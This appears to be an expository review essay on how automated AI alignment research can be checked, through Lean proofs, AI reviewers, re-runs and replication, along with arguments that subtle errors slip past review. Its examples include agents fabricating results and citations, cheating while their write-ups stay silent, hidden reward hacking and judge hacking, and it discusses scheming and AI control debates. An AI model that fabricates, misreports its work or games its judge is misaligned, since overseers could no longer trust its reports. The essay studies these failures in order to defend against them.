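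By the same calculation, reviewers could read only the 49 solved statements, which is about a twentieth of the work of reading all 1,000. A computer can remove some of the worst statements first. For *OpenFrontiers*, a benchmark of 200 research problems stated in Lean, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran Lean's standard automatic methods on each statement and found none that the methods could immediately prove or refute. Two AI reviewers then checked each statement, one for whether it matched the source and the other for errors in the Lean code.

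Kallel and El Louadi argue that such tools can never fully confirm that a formal statement matches an informal question. A machine can check the match only if someone first writes the question formally, and the same doubt then applies to that new version. Eventually a person has to judge whether a formal expression means what people intended. This argument rules out a guarantee, but an imperfect screen can still find many errors. For example, a definition of density is suspect if it gives the wrong answer for a simple arrangement whose density everyone knows.

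Machine-checked proofs can leave little for people to read. Kallel and El Louadi measured ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026, and found that the proofs were 379 times as long as the statements. However, the statement files contained 218 definitions written for these results. A reader must compare each with its standard meaning, which takes expertise in both the subject and Lean. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, because many people have already examined them.

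One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, led to a public dispute. A critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample failed a condition of the conjecture. The formal statement includes that condition in its standard form, so Lean's acceptance of the proof shows that the groups meet it. The file's other definitions may still not match what Connes meant. The statement is only 223 lines long, but four weeks after the release Kallel and El Louadi could find no public assessment of it by a qualified specialist.

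### How much of alignment fits this form

The case for formal guarantees is that testing is limited. A test covers a sample of situations, and a powerful AI system may meet others in which a single failure would do great harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, expect AI to write most such proofs, so that people need to trust only the checker and the specification. The recent results in mathematics make this division of labour more plausible than it was in 2023.

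Some alignment research already consists of theorems. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study two AI systems that argue before a judge about the outcome of a long computation, which may draw on human judgement. They prove that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing even if its opponent uses exponentially more. The judge has to examine only a few steps. When human answers are partly random, the theorem also requires small changes in those answers to have a limited effect on the outcome. Irving has formalised a version of the result in Lean.

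Other results could follow. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a stand-in reward as unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises it can lower the true reward. They prove that this almost never holds. If the system may adopt any behaviour, including random choices, it holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. The definitions are already mathematical, so the main work would be translating them and the proof into a form a machine can check.

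Proofs about trained models are harder. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small models trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Their proofs were shorter when they understood more of how the model worked. A language model is much larger, and its task has no specification as simple as "pick the largest number".

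That missing specification is the main objection to this approach. To prove that a model is honest, someone has to define honesty in terms of the model's calculations. The definition might require that the model never assert what it believes to be false, but researchers have no agreed formal definition of what a neural network believes. Even informally, honesty has several parts. Chen and colleagues' deception benchmarks, for instance, covered lying under pressure but not lying on instruction. A proof based on one definition may be of little use to someone who had another in mind.

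Supporters can reply that a definition need not capture everything people mean by a word. In the debate theorem, an honest answer is the correct result of a stated computation that can consult human judgement. People can read that definition and argue about whether it is what they want. Mathematicians make similar substitutions. The Kepler project replaced density in infinite space with density inside a finite container, and explained how to recover the original.

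Many useful properties can also be stated without such words. A team could try to prove that an agent's sandbox never lets it write to the monitor's records, without defining honesty. In 2009 a team did comparable work on ordinary software, proving that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Such a proof still assumes that the hardware behaves as described. Kallel and El Louadi trace this point to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about a program cannot establish how a physical machine will behave.

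This reply is convincing for the software around a model, but only partly convincing for the model itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) divides an argument for safety into four claims: the system has become good at the debate game, being good at the game implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. A theorem can support the second claim, given assumptions about the human judges. The other three depend on experiments and on knowledge of how people will use the system.

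Agents may eventually prove hundreds of theorems from one definition of honesty and one set of assumptions about judges. Lean would check every proof, but a mistake in the definition would undermine all of them as evidence of safety. By the priority rule, an expert's time is far better spent on that definition than on any single proof, ideally before the agents start.

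## View three: let AI reviewers and replicators check first

Much alignment research has no trustworthy score or theorem to support it. Someone still has to read the experimental claim or audit, inspect the code and rerun the experiment. Supporters of the third view would have AI do this first, and have people review only the findings that pass or that the checkers dispute.

Their main argument is that checking research is easier than producing it, which was also the argument behind OpenAI's 2022 plan, which Leike helped to write. Someone looking for a training method has to search through many ideas, most of which fail. A critic already has the finished method and needs only one serious flaw to reject it. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying published research, similarly argues that comparing a program with the paper that describes it is simpler than writing the program from the paper.

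AI checking is also cheap. At the rates in Chen and colleagues' project, AI review of 200 findings, at an hour each, would cost $800 in total, while one 10-hour check by a person would cost $1,500. If the agents double their output, the team can double the number of AI reviewers the same day.

Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems split the work into small pieces and debated the difficult points. But he thinks evaluation is much easier if the research is only as good as that of top human experts, which is the level automated alignment research has to reach first.

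He also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. You can judge a physics textbook by working through its claims, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Most real judgements combine the two. A manager's code review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee hides, so how much the manager can rely on it depends on what else they know about the employee. In the same way, a tidy report is weaker evidence when it comes from an agent that oversells its work than when it comes from a colleague who admits problems. A team that checks agents' research therefore needs records of how the agents did it as well as the final paper.

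### Five forms of checking

AI can check a finding in at least five ways.

1. A critic reads the paper. It looks for contradictions, faulty arithmetic, citations that do not support the text and conclusions stronger than the data. It can also point out a missing control. It has little chance of noticing an invented number that is the same everywhere in the paper.

2. A reviewer compares the claims with the code. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, describe a system that turns each claim into a record of its method, dataset, settings and result, then looks for the code that matches. This can expose a result that someone typed into the program, a module that never runs, artificial data in place of the named dataset, or test answers that leaked into training. Reading the code cannot establish that this version of it produced the reported numbers.

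3. An agent re-runs the experiment. It installs the software, repairs small problems such as wrong file paths, runs the program and compares the results. Like any reproduction, this exposes invented numbers and broken code but not a badly chosen measure. The check also needs complete files. Of the 188 agent-written projects that Shen and colleagues considered, they could not audit 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. A laboratory can avoid this by saving everything its own agents use.

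4. An agent replicates the finding from the written description alone. It never sees the original code, so it cannot copy a bug, and a new run is unlikely to repeat the same luck. If the results differ, however, either side may have made the mistake. A flaw in the design itself, such as a missing control, passes straight into the replication.

5. Two agents debate before a human judge. One defends the finding and the other attacks it. They answer each other's points until the disagreement comes down to something small enough for the judge to check, such as whether a particular comparison rules out another explanation. Debate can therefore reach errors of interpretation that no re-run would expose. It fails when neither agent sees the flaw, or when the judge cannot follow the decisive point.

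The case for debate still rests more on theory than on tests with real research findings. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues supports debate under assumptions about the judge. In Nie and colleagues' proof checker, one model alleges errors and another decides whether they are real, which resembles a short debate without a human judge. Researchers have tested the other four forms much more directly.

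### How many errors AI reviewers find

An early test of AI reviewers, called SPOT, gave discouraging results. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. When they ran each model eight times, it rarely found the same errors again.

Newer systems do far better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on the 29 SPOT errors that concern equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55%), and Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (90%). The tool divides a paper into parts, uses more compute on the hard ones, then merges the reports and searches the web for signs that they contain anything invented. In one paper it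 constructed a counterexample to a false step that the single call had accepted. The best result in the original SPOT study was 21%, but Jayaram and colleagues graded more generously, accepting any equivalent description of an error, so only part of the increase comes from better models.

The test contained no sound papers, so it measured how often the tool catches errors but not how often it passes sound work. A survey gives some indication of how often it raises false alarms. Google let authors try an earlier version before submitting to two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents found the comments mostly or entirely factual, though over 90% found them helpful. An author can quickly dismiss a wrong comment, but an automatic screen might discard the finding because of it.

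The most informative recent test covers both kinds of mistake. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 new papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors were in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, and ranged from subtle (a changed sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers. The table shows the share of planted errors that seven of them found.

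| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence instruction | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence instruction | 29% | 34% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical, the team's own system | 71% | 77% |

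Claude Code is a coding agent, here running Opus 4.7 with tools for calculation and for fetching papers. With the one-sentence instruction, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any code. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 substantial scripts to check the mathematics and numbers, but it never fetched a cited paper. Skepthical, which has to fetch cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. In machine learning, where the models' existing knowledge of the literature was better, Skepthical's advantage disappeared. Two small models that other teams had trained on human reviews found less than 3% of the errors, so a system that writes convincing reviews may be nearly useless for screening papers.

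Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, or about seven per paper. The judges (a panel of AI models plus mechanical checks) found only about 3% of these objections clearly false. But a screen that rejected every finding with an objection would reject almost everything, so a team needs a rule for which objections matter. Objections to mathematics deserve the least trust. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

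When a flaw is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can ruin a measurement. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a problem with 17% of the references in surveys of AI research. A re-audit using the papers' source files put the rate of fabricated references at about 0.14%. At that rate, 10,000 references would contain 14 fabrications. A check that caught all 14 but also flagged 1% of the genuine references would raise about 114 alarms, 100 of them false.

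Zubeldia and colleagues did not plant missing controls or faulty interpretations, because it is hard to agree on the right answer in those cases. The catch rates they report therefore apply to more mechanical flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of this evidence, reports that agents assessing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Whether a research proposal is worth pursuing is even less clear-cut.

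### Code that passes its tests

Errors in code can be harder to find than errors in papers. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) gave an AI auditor short programs that had passed their visible tests, some of which later failed hidden ones. One reading caught 11% of the defective programs, and eight readings together caught 30% but also flagged 16% of the correct programs. By the precision formula, screening with eight readings would raise precision only from 50% to 55% if half of the programs were correct. Many of the missed defects may have been impossible to detect, since two AI raters judged that in 44 of 57 cases the specification didn't settle what the program should do.

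The wording of the task affected the results as much as the number of readings. On scientific programs, the auditor at first saw the whole research problem, although each program was supposed to solve only one step. It flagged 88% of the defective programs and 69% of the correct ones, partly because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task around the step, those figures fell to 73% and 36%. Given 100 sound and 100 flawed programs, a team would keep 31 sound and 12 flawed ones with the first wording, and 64 sound and 27 flawed ones with the second. Precision would hardly change (72% and 70%), but it would keep twice as much sound work.

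### Fabricated results

An AI reviewer that only reads the paper can recommend accepting fabricated work. *BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on papers that an agent had fabricated, and they accepted up to 82% of them, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). Often a reviewer raised a concern about integrity and recommended acceptance anyway. A team could still use such a reviewer by acting on its specific concerns and ignoring its overall verdict. Asking the reviewers to be more careful was not enough. With one set of instructions, OpenAI's o3 model flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the papers that weren't fabricated, and GPT-4.1 flagged none.

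Those models are now old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written papers in which 21% of the claims were fabricated and AI reviewers missed 86% of those. *MLReplicate* (2026) put 45 papers from six autonomous research systems through an automated review, which accepted 10. Experienced researchers were much more critical of those 10 and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

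Much of this is a problem of access to code and logs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested AI auditors on papers from automated research systems, some with a hidden fault in the method, such as reporting only the best of many results. The auditors' accuracy was 54% with the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and rose to 82% with the code and full logs. An auditor can't detect that a reported result was the best of twenty without a record of the other nineteen. Logs of commands and results are also safer evidence than an agent's visible reasoning, because that reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models do their work, as the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

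Ordinary programs can do some of this checking without AI judgement. Dong wrote 49 reports in which a number disagreed with the results file or the run log, and a program that traced every number to its source caught all of them. It caught none of 25 other reports whose wrong result also appeared in the file and the log, but the AI auditor flagged 23 of those. Programs and the auditor also complemented each other on faulty datasets. Out of 140, a program that checked each dataset against its documentation caught 92, the auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112, with false alarms on 3% of the clean datasets. Dong worked alone and built the faults himself, so the exact rates may not hold for natural errors.

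### Google's Science One audit

In July 2026 Google presented an audit that applied several of these checks to the same set of papers. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) summarises the audit, and *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Five autonomous research systems each wrote 15 papers on problems such as placing AI models across processors or routing data cheaply between clouds. The audit checked whether a re-run reproduced the reported score, whether the code broke the rules of the task, whether the references existed, and whether the paper described the method that the code used.

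| System | Score came back | Code broke the rules | References that do not exist | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

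Google built Science One to pass checks like these, so its first place is weak evidence that it does better research. Adapting the other systems to these tasks also hurt some of them, AI Scientist-v2 most of all. The table is more useful for comparing the checks. Re-running DeepScientist's experiments reproduced its scores in 11 of 12 cases, so a team that did only that would have trusted it, yet two thirds of its papers described a different method from the one in the code and a fifth of its references did not exist. Even Science One wrote one paper about a solver guided by a language model when its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

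A re-run could fail for several reasons. AI Scientist-v2 often submitted the code for one experiment but reported a good score from another. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because a helper file was missing, which is little evidence of whether the original score was real. Somebody has to check why a re-run failed before discarding the finding.

People confirmed every flag from the first three checks, but only a sample of the verdicts on method and code. They had less chance to find what the AI judges had missed. In one case, DeepScientist's program rearranged a table in a way that raised the score but made the columns meaningless. Only two of five judges noticed, so the paper counts as clean. AI-Researcher did the same thing and was flagged. A team should look into any disagreement among its judges, especially if the minority can point to a line of code.

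### When AI repeats the work

Agents have become good at re-running code that already works. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from released code, the top agent of 2024 scored 21%, but a late-2025 model reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Agents do worse on ordinary papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on one result from each of 100 recent machine-learning papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of results when code, data and trained models had been released, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when there was no code.

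Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models, so current agents can probably do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing time budget on average, so lack of computing time was not the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to write out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

These rates make a successful replication much more informative than a failed one. Suppose half of a team's findings are sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones. (The 5% is a guess.) A finding the agent reproduces is then 89% likely to be sound. One it fails to reproduce is still 38% likely to be sound, not far below the initial 50%. A team that discarded every finding the agent failed to reproduce would lose 59 of every 100 sound ones. It should accept the reproduced findings with more confidence and send the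 others to another check.

Replication with new data is a different test, and a negative result can be correct. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. Twenty had held up and 19 had not, so an agent could not do well by always approving. GPT-5 matched the human team's verdict on 30 of the 39 claims (77%), and the smaller GPT-5-mini did so on 19, about as many as chance would give. GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for carrying out the analysis, so much of the difficulty was in other steps, including interpreting the results. Its verdicts got worse when it had to write the analysis code itself.

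The agents were worst at finding suitable new data on the web. GPT-5 found every source it needed for only 3 of 19 studies. Alignment researchers have less trouble getting new data, since they can often generate it by running a model again. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes another test, now in development, of whether agents can judge if a result holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data. Agents that could do this would help identify findings that depend on one arbitrary choice, which neither a re-run nor a faithful replication would reveal.

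### Persuasive write-ups

Benchmarks usually give an AI reviewer a paper that contains errors. In daily use, the reviewer also reads an agent's explanation of why the work is fine. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes how these reviews tend to fail. Reviewers missed cheating much more often when they hadn't been told what kind to look for, and the write-up occasionally persuaded even those who had been told. When the working agent launched its own reviewer, the agent's instructions sometimes made the review much milder. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's opinion of quality could be a poor guide to real progress, and a team that ranked findings by it could put the worst ones first.

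Greenblatt once had several agents work separately on raising a score, then asked a model to merge their approaches and explain the differences. One approach was plainly cheating, but the model's explanation didn't mention it, and he spent time combining and tuning the results before he found out. When he asked about cheating, the model's answer identified it immediately.

Greenblatt spelled out what counted as cheating, gave the review to a separate agent, and had an agent with a fresh memory finish whatever the review found missing. He also ran several agents on the same task and had a reviewer compare their work. Together these measures mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but they made the output slower and more bloated, and reviewers were still fooled to some extent. More checking did not always help. A very thorough checklist seemed to make Opus 4.6 worse, because the model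 spent too long on unproductive steps. Asking a model to look for issues can also lead it to assume there must be one. Once a model kept asking Greenblatt which problem he was hinting at when there was none.

Greenblatt's experience fits the measurements on two points. Specific instructions greatly improved most of Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewers, and access to the records helped auditors more than a polished paper did.

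### Building a first screen

A sensible screen first gives the reviewer the original task, the claim in one sentence, the code, the data and the complete logs, including failed runs, but withholds the agent's explanation. The reviewer writes down what the evidence supports, then reads the explanation and compares the two. The team writes the reviewer's instructions itself. An agent that replicates the finding should get the method without the result, so that it cannot adjust its work until the expected number appears. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) does this in 310 tasks by removing a results figure from each paper and asking an agent to recreate it. If possible, the reviewer should be a different model from the author, since copies of one model may miss the same errors.

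The instructions should list the flaws to look for, such as selection among runs, a missing control or a measure that does not fit the concept, with a separate question for each. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover, the number of defective programs it flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25 of 56. The screen should also require the important steps, because Claude Code was allowed to check sources but did not fetch any of the cited papers.

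Every objection needs evidence that someone else can verify, such as a line of code, a log entry or a calculation that a program can repeat, and so does every approval. Salunkhe and colleagues' AI auditor treats the agent's report as a set of unproven claims and traces each number to the run that produced it. If the records do not settle a question, the auditor recalculates the result from the saved outputs. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders. A screen built this way can accept findings with a complete evidence trail, reject those with a confirmed fatal flaw, and send the rest to a replicator or a person.

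The team then has to measure how well the screen works. It can take findings that have passed a full check, plant a known error in each, and mix them into the normal stream. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 713 such errors, and it sets useful standards for planting them. The error should invalidate a main claim, be hard to spot, and leave no accidental clues. For example, a team could replace the average of ten runs with the best run's result and update the table, the text and the conclusion to match. The reviewer gets credit only if it identifies the planted error, since it may object to something unrelated.

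If the screen catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate on errors of that sort is probably between 67% and 89%. The mix of planted errors matters as much as the number. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of arithmetic errors and 20% of missing controls. On a test with equal numbers of each, it catches 55%. If four out of five flaws in the agents' real work are missing controls and the rest are arithmetic errors, it catches only 34%. The team can estimate the real mix from the random full checks it already needs for Deming's method.

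The team measures the pass rate by running the screen on unaltered findings that people have checked closely. Dong read every flag the auditor raised on his supposedly clean reports and datasets and found that some were correct, because he had introduced real defects by accident. He would otherwise have counted those flags as false alarms. The team also has to repeat both measurements whenever it changes the model or the instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence instruction, and the models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught.

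## View four: the errors that pass review are the dangerous ones

A team can plant errors to measure how often its screen catches them, but this only tests the screen on the kinds it planted. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with kinds of error the team didn't anticipate. They argue that people can check automated alignment research at every stage and still confidently conclude that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to mislead them.

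Their argument concerns a chain of AI agents in which each generation helps make the next one safe. Agents and people study the next model and produce an overall safety assessment, which includes an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the risk looks low enough, the developer puts the model to work, and it helps assess its successor. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new model's research well enough to assess that successor.

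### The four premises

1. Alignment research needs fuzzy tasks. Researchers have to decide how much a stand-in test reveals about a powerful model, how to combine many results, and which lines of work deserve more effort. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, agrees that the main bottleneck is no longer technical execution. It is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. In March 2026 he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement of whether a precise question captures the right concern within 18 months.

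2. People judge some of these tasks badly, and in a consistent direction. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

3. Training on human approval leaves the errors that people miss. Training rewards an agent when its work looks right to a judge, so wherever the judge is mistaken, it rewards the mistake. Agents may also make errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test.

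4. An overall safety assessment may have to be right the first time. Physics recovered from the aether because later experiments exposed the mistake. If an optimistic assessment leads a developer to release a misaligned model, the harm may come before anyone can correct the assessment.

Current models make many errors, but these are weak evidence for the third premise. GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but anyone who knows the task is impossible would not believe the claim. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

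Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, argues in an online reply to Leike that the fuzzy steps cannot be separated from the rest, so a team could not contain the problem by having people check only those steps. An agent that writes a program makes dozens of small judgements about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to point out, which is too many for people to double-check. He also expects the judgements to get worse as the work goes beyond human ability. A model can learn to explain a proof clearly because people have written so many explanations. Where there is less such material, training has to rely more on people's preferences, which are a weaker guide.

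### When sound findings give a wrong answer

An assessment can go wrong because some of its findings are flawed, or because the team combines sound findings badly. In the example of ten papers that share an assumption, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that it might be the "persona selection model", the theory that an AI assistant behaves like one character that training has picked out from the many it can play.

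A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, before any research, a model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers each report a test that a model always passes if it isn't scheming. If the assumption the papers share is correct, a scheming model passes each test half the time. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test.

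Suppose each of the ten papers correctly reports that, on its own, it lowers the probability of scheming from 50% to about 35%. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the probability is 0.25%, but the correct answer is about 9%. A scheming model would hardly ever pass all ten tests if the assumption they share were correct, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that it is wrong. More papers of the same kind do not reduce that risk, so the probability would still be about 9% after 100 of them.

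Full checks on all ten papers would find nothing to reject, so a team can't fix this error by sorting findings one at a time. It has to look for what the findings have in common. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help. But some dependencies will be unknown, and papers can share a weakness even if no two appear related. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so fails at once.

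Using fewer papers makes the combination simpler. But if an agent chooses the few that matter most, the team has to trust the agent's choice, which is another fuzzy judgement.

### What a filter selects

A filter removes the flaws it can detect, so the flaws left among the accepted findings are mostly of the kinds it tends to miss. Suppose the screen that catches 80% of flawed findings receives 100 of them in a month, 80 with obvious flaws and 20 with subtle ones. If it catches 95% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, it lets through 4 obvious and 16 subtle. The share of flawed findings with subtle flaws rises from 20% before screening to 80% among those that pass.

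So far this is not an argument against screening, because the screen has removed 80 flawed findings and added none. The problem arises when the team trains its agents to pass the screen. An agent can learn to pass by fixing obvious flaws or by making them subtle. Suppose it does each half the time and the screen stays the same.

| | Before training | Halfway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound findings produced | 100 | 120 | 140 |
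| Findings with obvious flaws | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Findings with subtle flaws | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Sound findings accepted | 90 | 108 | 126 |
| Obvious flaws accepted | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Subtle flaws accepted | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Subtle flaws as a share of accepted findings | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| Precision | 82% | 76% | 72% |

The agents have improved and now produce 140 sound findings instead of 100. But the screen's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 20%, and the findings it accepts are less reliable than before. The drop in rejections from 90 to 26 a month looks like progress, and a team that kept planting obvious errors would not notice the problem, because the screen would still catch 95% of them.

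Random full checks would reveal the decline if reviewers can recognise the subtle flaws. The earlier arithmetic assumed that a full check is always right. That assumption fails if human judgement of a task is systematically flawed, and reviewers would then report that precision had risen to 100%.

The result depends on how often training fixes a flaw rather than hiding it. In this example, precision improves if agents fix more than three quarters of their obvious flaws. Bowkis and colleagues give no estimate of that share, and it probably varies a lot between tasks. Writing code that runs is often the easiest way to convince a reviewer who runs it. On a question that nobody can test, a better-argued wrong answer may convince a reviewer just as well as the right answer.

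Experiments suggest that training can improve a model's work and can also teach it to hide problems or exploit its judge. Carlsmith cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's reward hacking but did not remove it. In a research update on training models through debate, Pfau reports more accurate proposals "alongside judge hacking", in which a debater exploits the judge's weaknesses.

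Researchers can adapt to a filter even when nobody trains on its verdicts. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a loop in which automated reviewers reward a certain kind of manuscript, automated researchers produce more of it, and other kinds of work become rarer. It cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. A team using such a filter could therefore also lose some of its most original sound work.

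### Slop, scheming and institutions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had already argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that work which looks good but solves nothing is a bigger danger than scheming. In his simplified picture of the future, early transformative AI, roughly as capable as a person, comes before superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and he sees helping to solve them as the early AI's main job.

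Wentworth thinks the typical route to disaster starts when a lab asks an early AI to solve alignment and gets "slop", work that looks fine at first glance. The lab can't test the solution on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. It comes to believe the problem is solved and builds the more powerful system.

Wentworth describes several variants of this failure. The AI may flatter the team with clever arguments that its favourite ideas will work. The team may ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get back arguments with subtle holes, because arguments that persuade these particular researchers are easier to find than a real solution. Someone may correctly establish that the AI is not scheming, but its answer can still be wrong. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. If there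 are more than two stages, each generation of AI has to solve the problems of the next, so the same failure can happen at every step.

Wentworth's essay criticized control research. Buck Shlegeris, one of the field's main proponents, replied that the essay described its limitations reasonably well, but he was not convinced that control should therefore get less than about 20% of the effort that goes into AI safety research. He thought that preventing early AI from escaping or sabotaging research seemed valuable in almost any future. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their main disagreement but had not fully debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

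*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which holds that a lack of capability limits the research, so it will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, a laboratory that waits for better agents before it learns how to use their work may find that a year is too short.

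### Where the replies apply

Human research has hidden errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't undermine their premises about fuzzy tasks and flawed judgement, which apply to people as much as to agents, but it does challenge their further claim that automation makes the problem worse. They defend that claim by citing differences between agents and people. Training pushes agents towards approval more strongly than anything pushes human researchers towards it, agents are more alike, and they can produce more than reviewers have time to read. Agents' arguments may also come to depend on concepts that people do not have.

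Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must also think people would recognise a solution written by a colleague. People should then be able to recognise an equally good solution from an agent, except that they have less evidence that the agent is trying to do honest research.

A team can also protect itself by trusting AI-generated findings less. In the example of the ten papers, someone who allows for a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong arrives at 9% and does not release the model. Hidden errors therefore need not lead to overconfidence. But Bowkis and colleagues want an assessment that is accurate and also shows low risk, and discounting helps only with accuracy. Thousands of papers might then do little to justify a release, which would make the plan useless, though not disastrous. The discount also has to be about the right size, and choosing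 that size is itself a fuzzy task.

Another reply, from Carlsmith, is that people judge some tasks badly today but won't always, because companies will pay for better evaluation, which research on making AI more capable also needs. For example, a company that asks its models for a plan to build more powerful systems might get one that appeals to the company's own mistaken theories. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, finds Wentworth's argument plausible and also sees a convergence of interests between alignment and capabilities research.

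It does not help with the need to be right the first time, since a company may not be able to repeat a failed safety assessment the way it can repeat a failed training run. Carlsmith also worries that companies will train AI on tasks they can score until its general ability carries over to tasks that are harder to score. That might take much more powerful systems, with a greater risk of scheming. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the ability would carry over at all. Models already write well, but this is little evidence about tasks that people judge badly, because people can judge writing and give reliable feedback on it.

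Carlsmith's plan to automate experimental work before conceptual work includes experiments on evaluation. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who miss the flaws, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people see them. They could also train a model on easy problems and measure how it does on harder ones that people can still grade.

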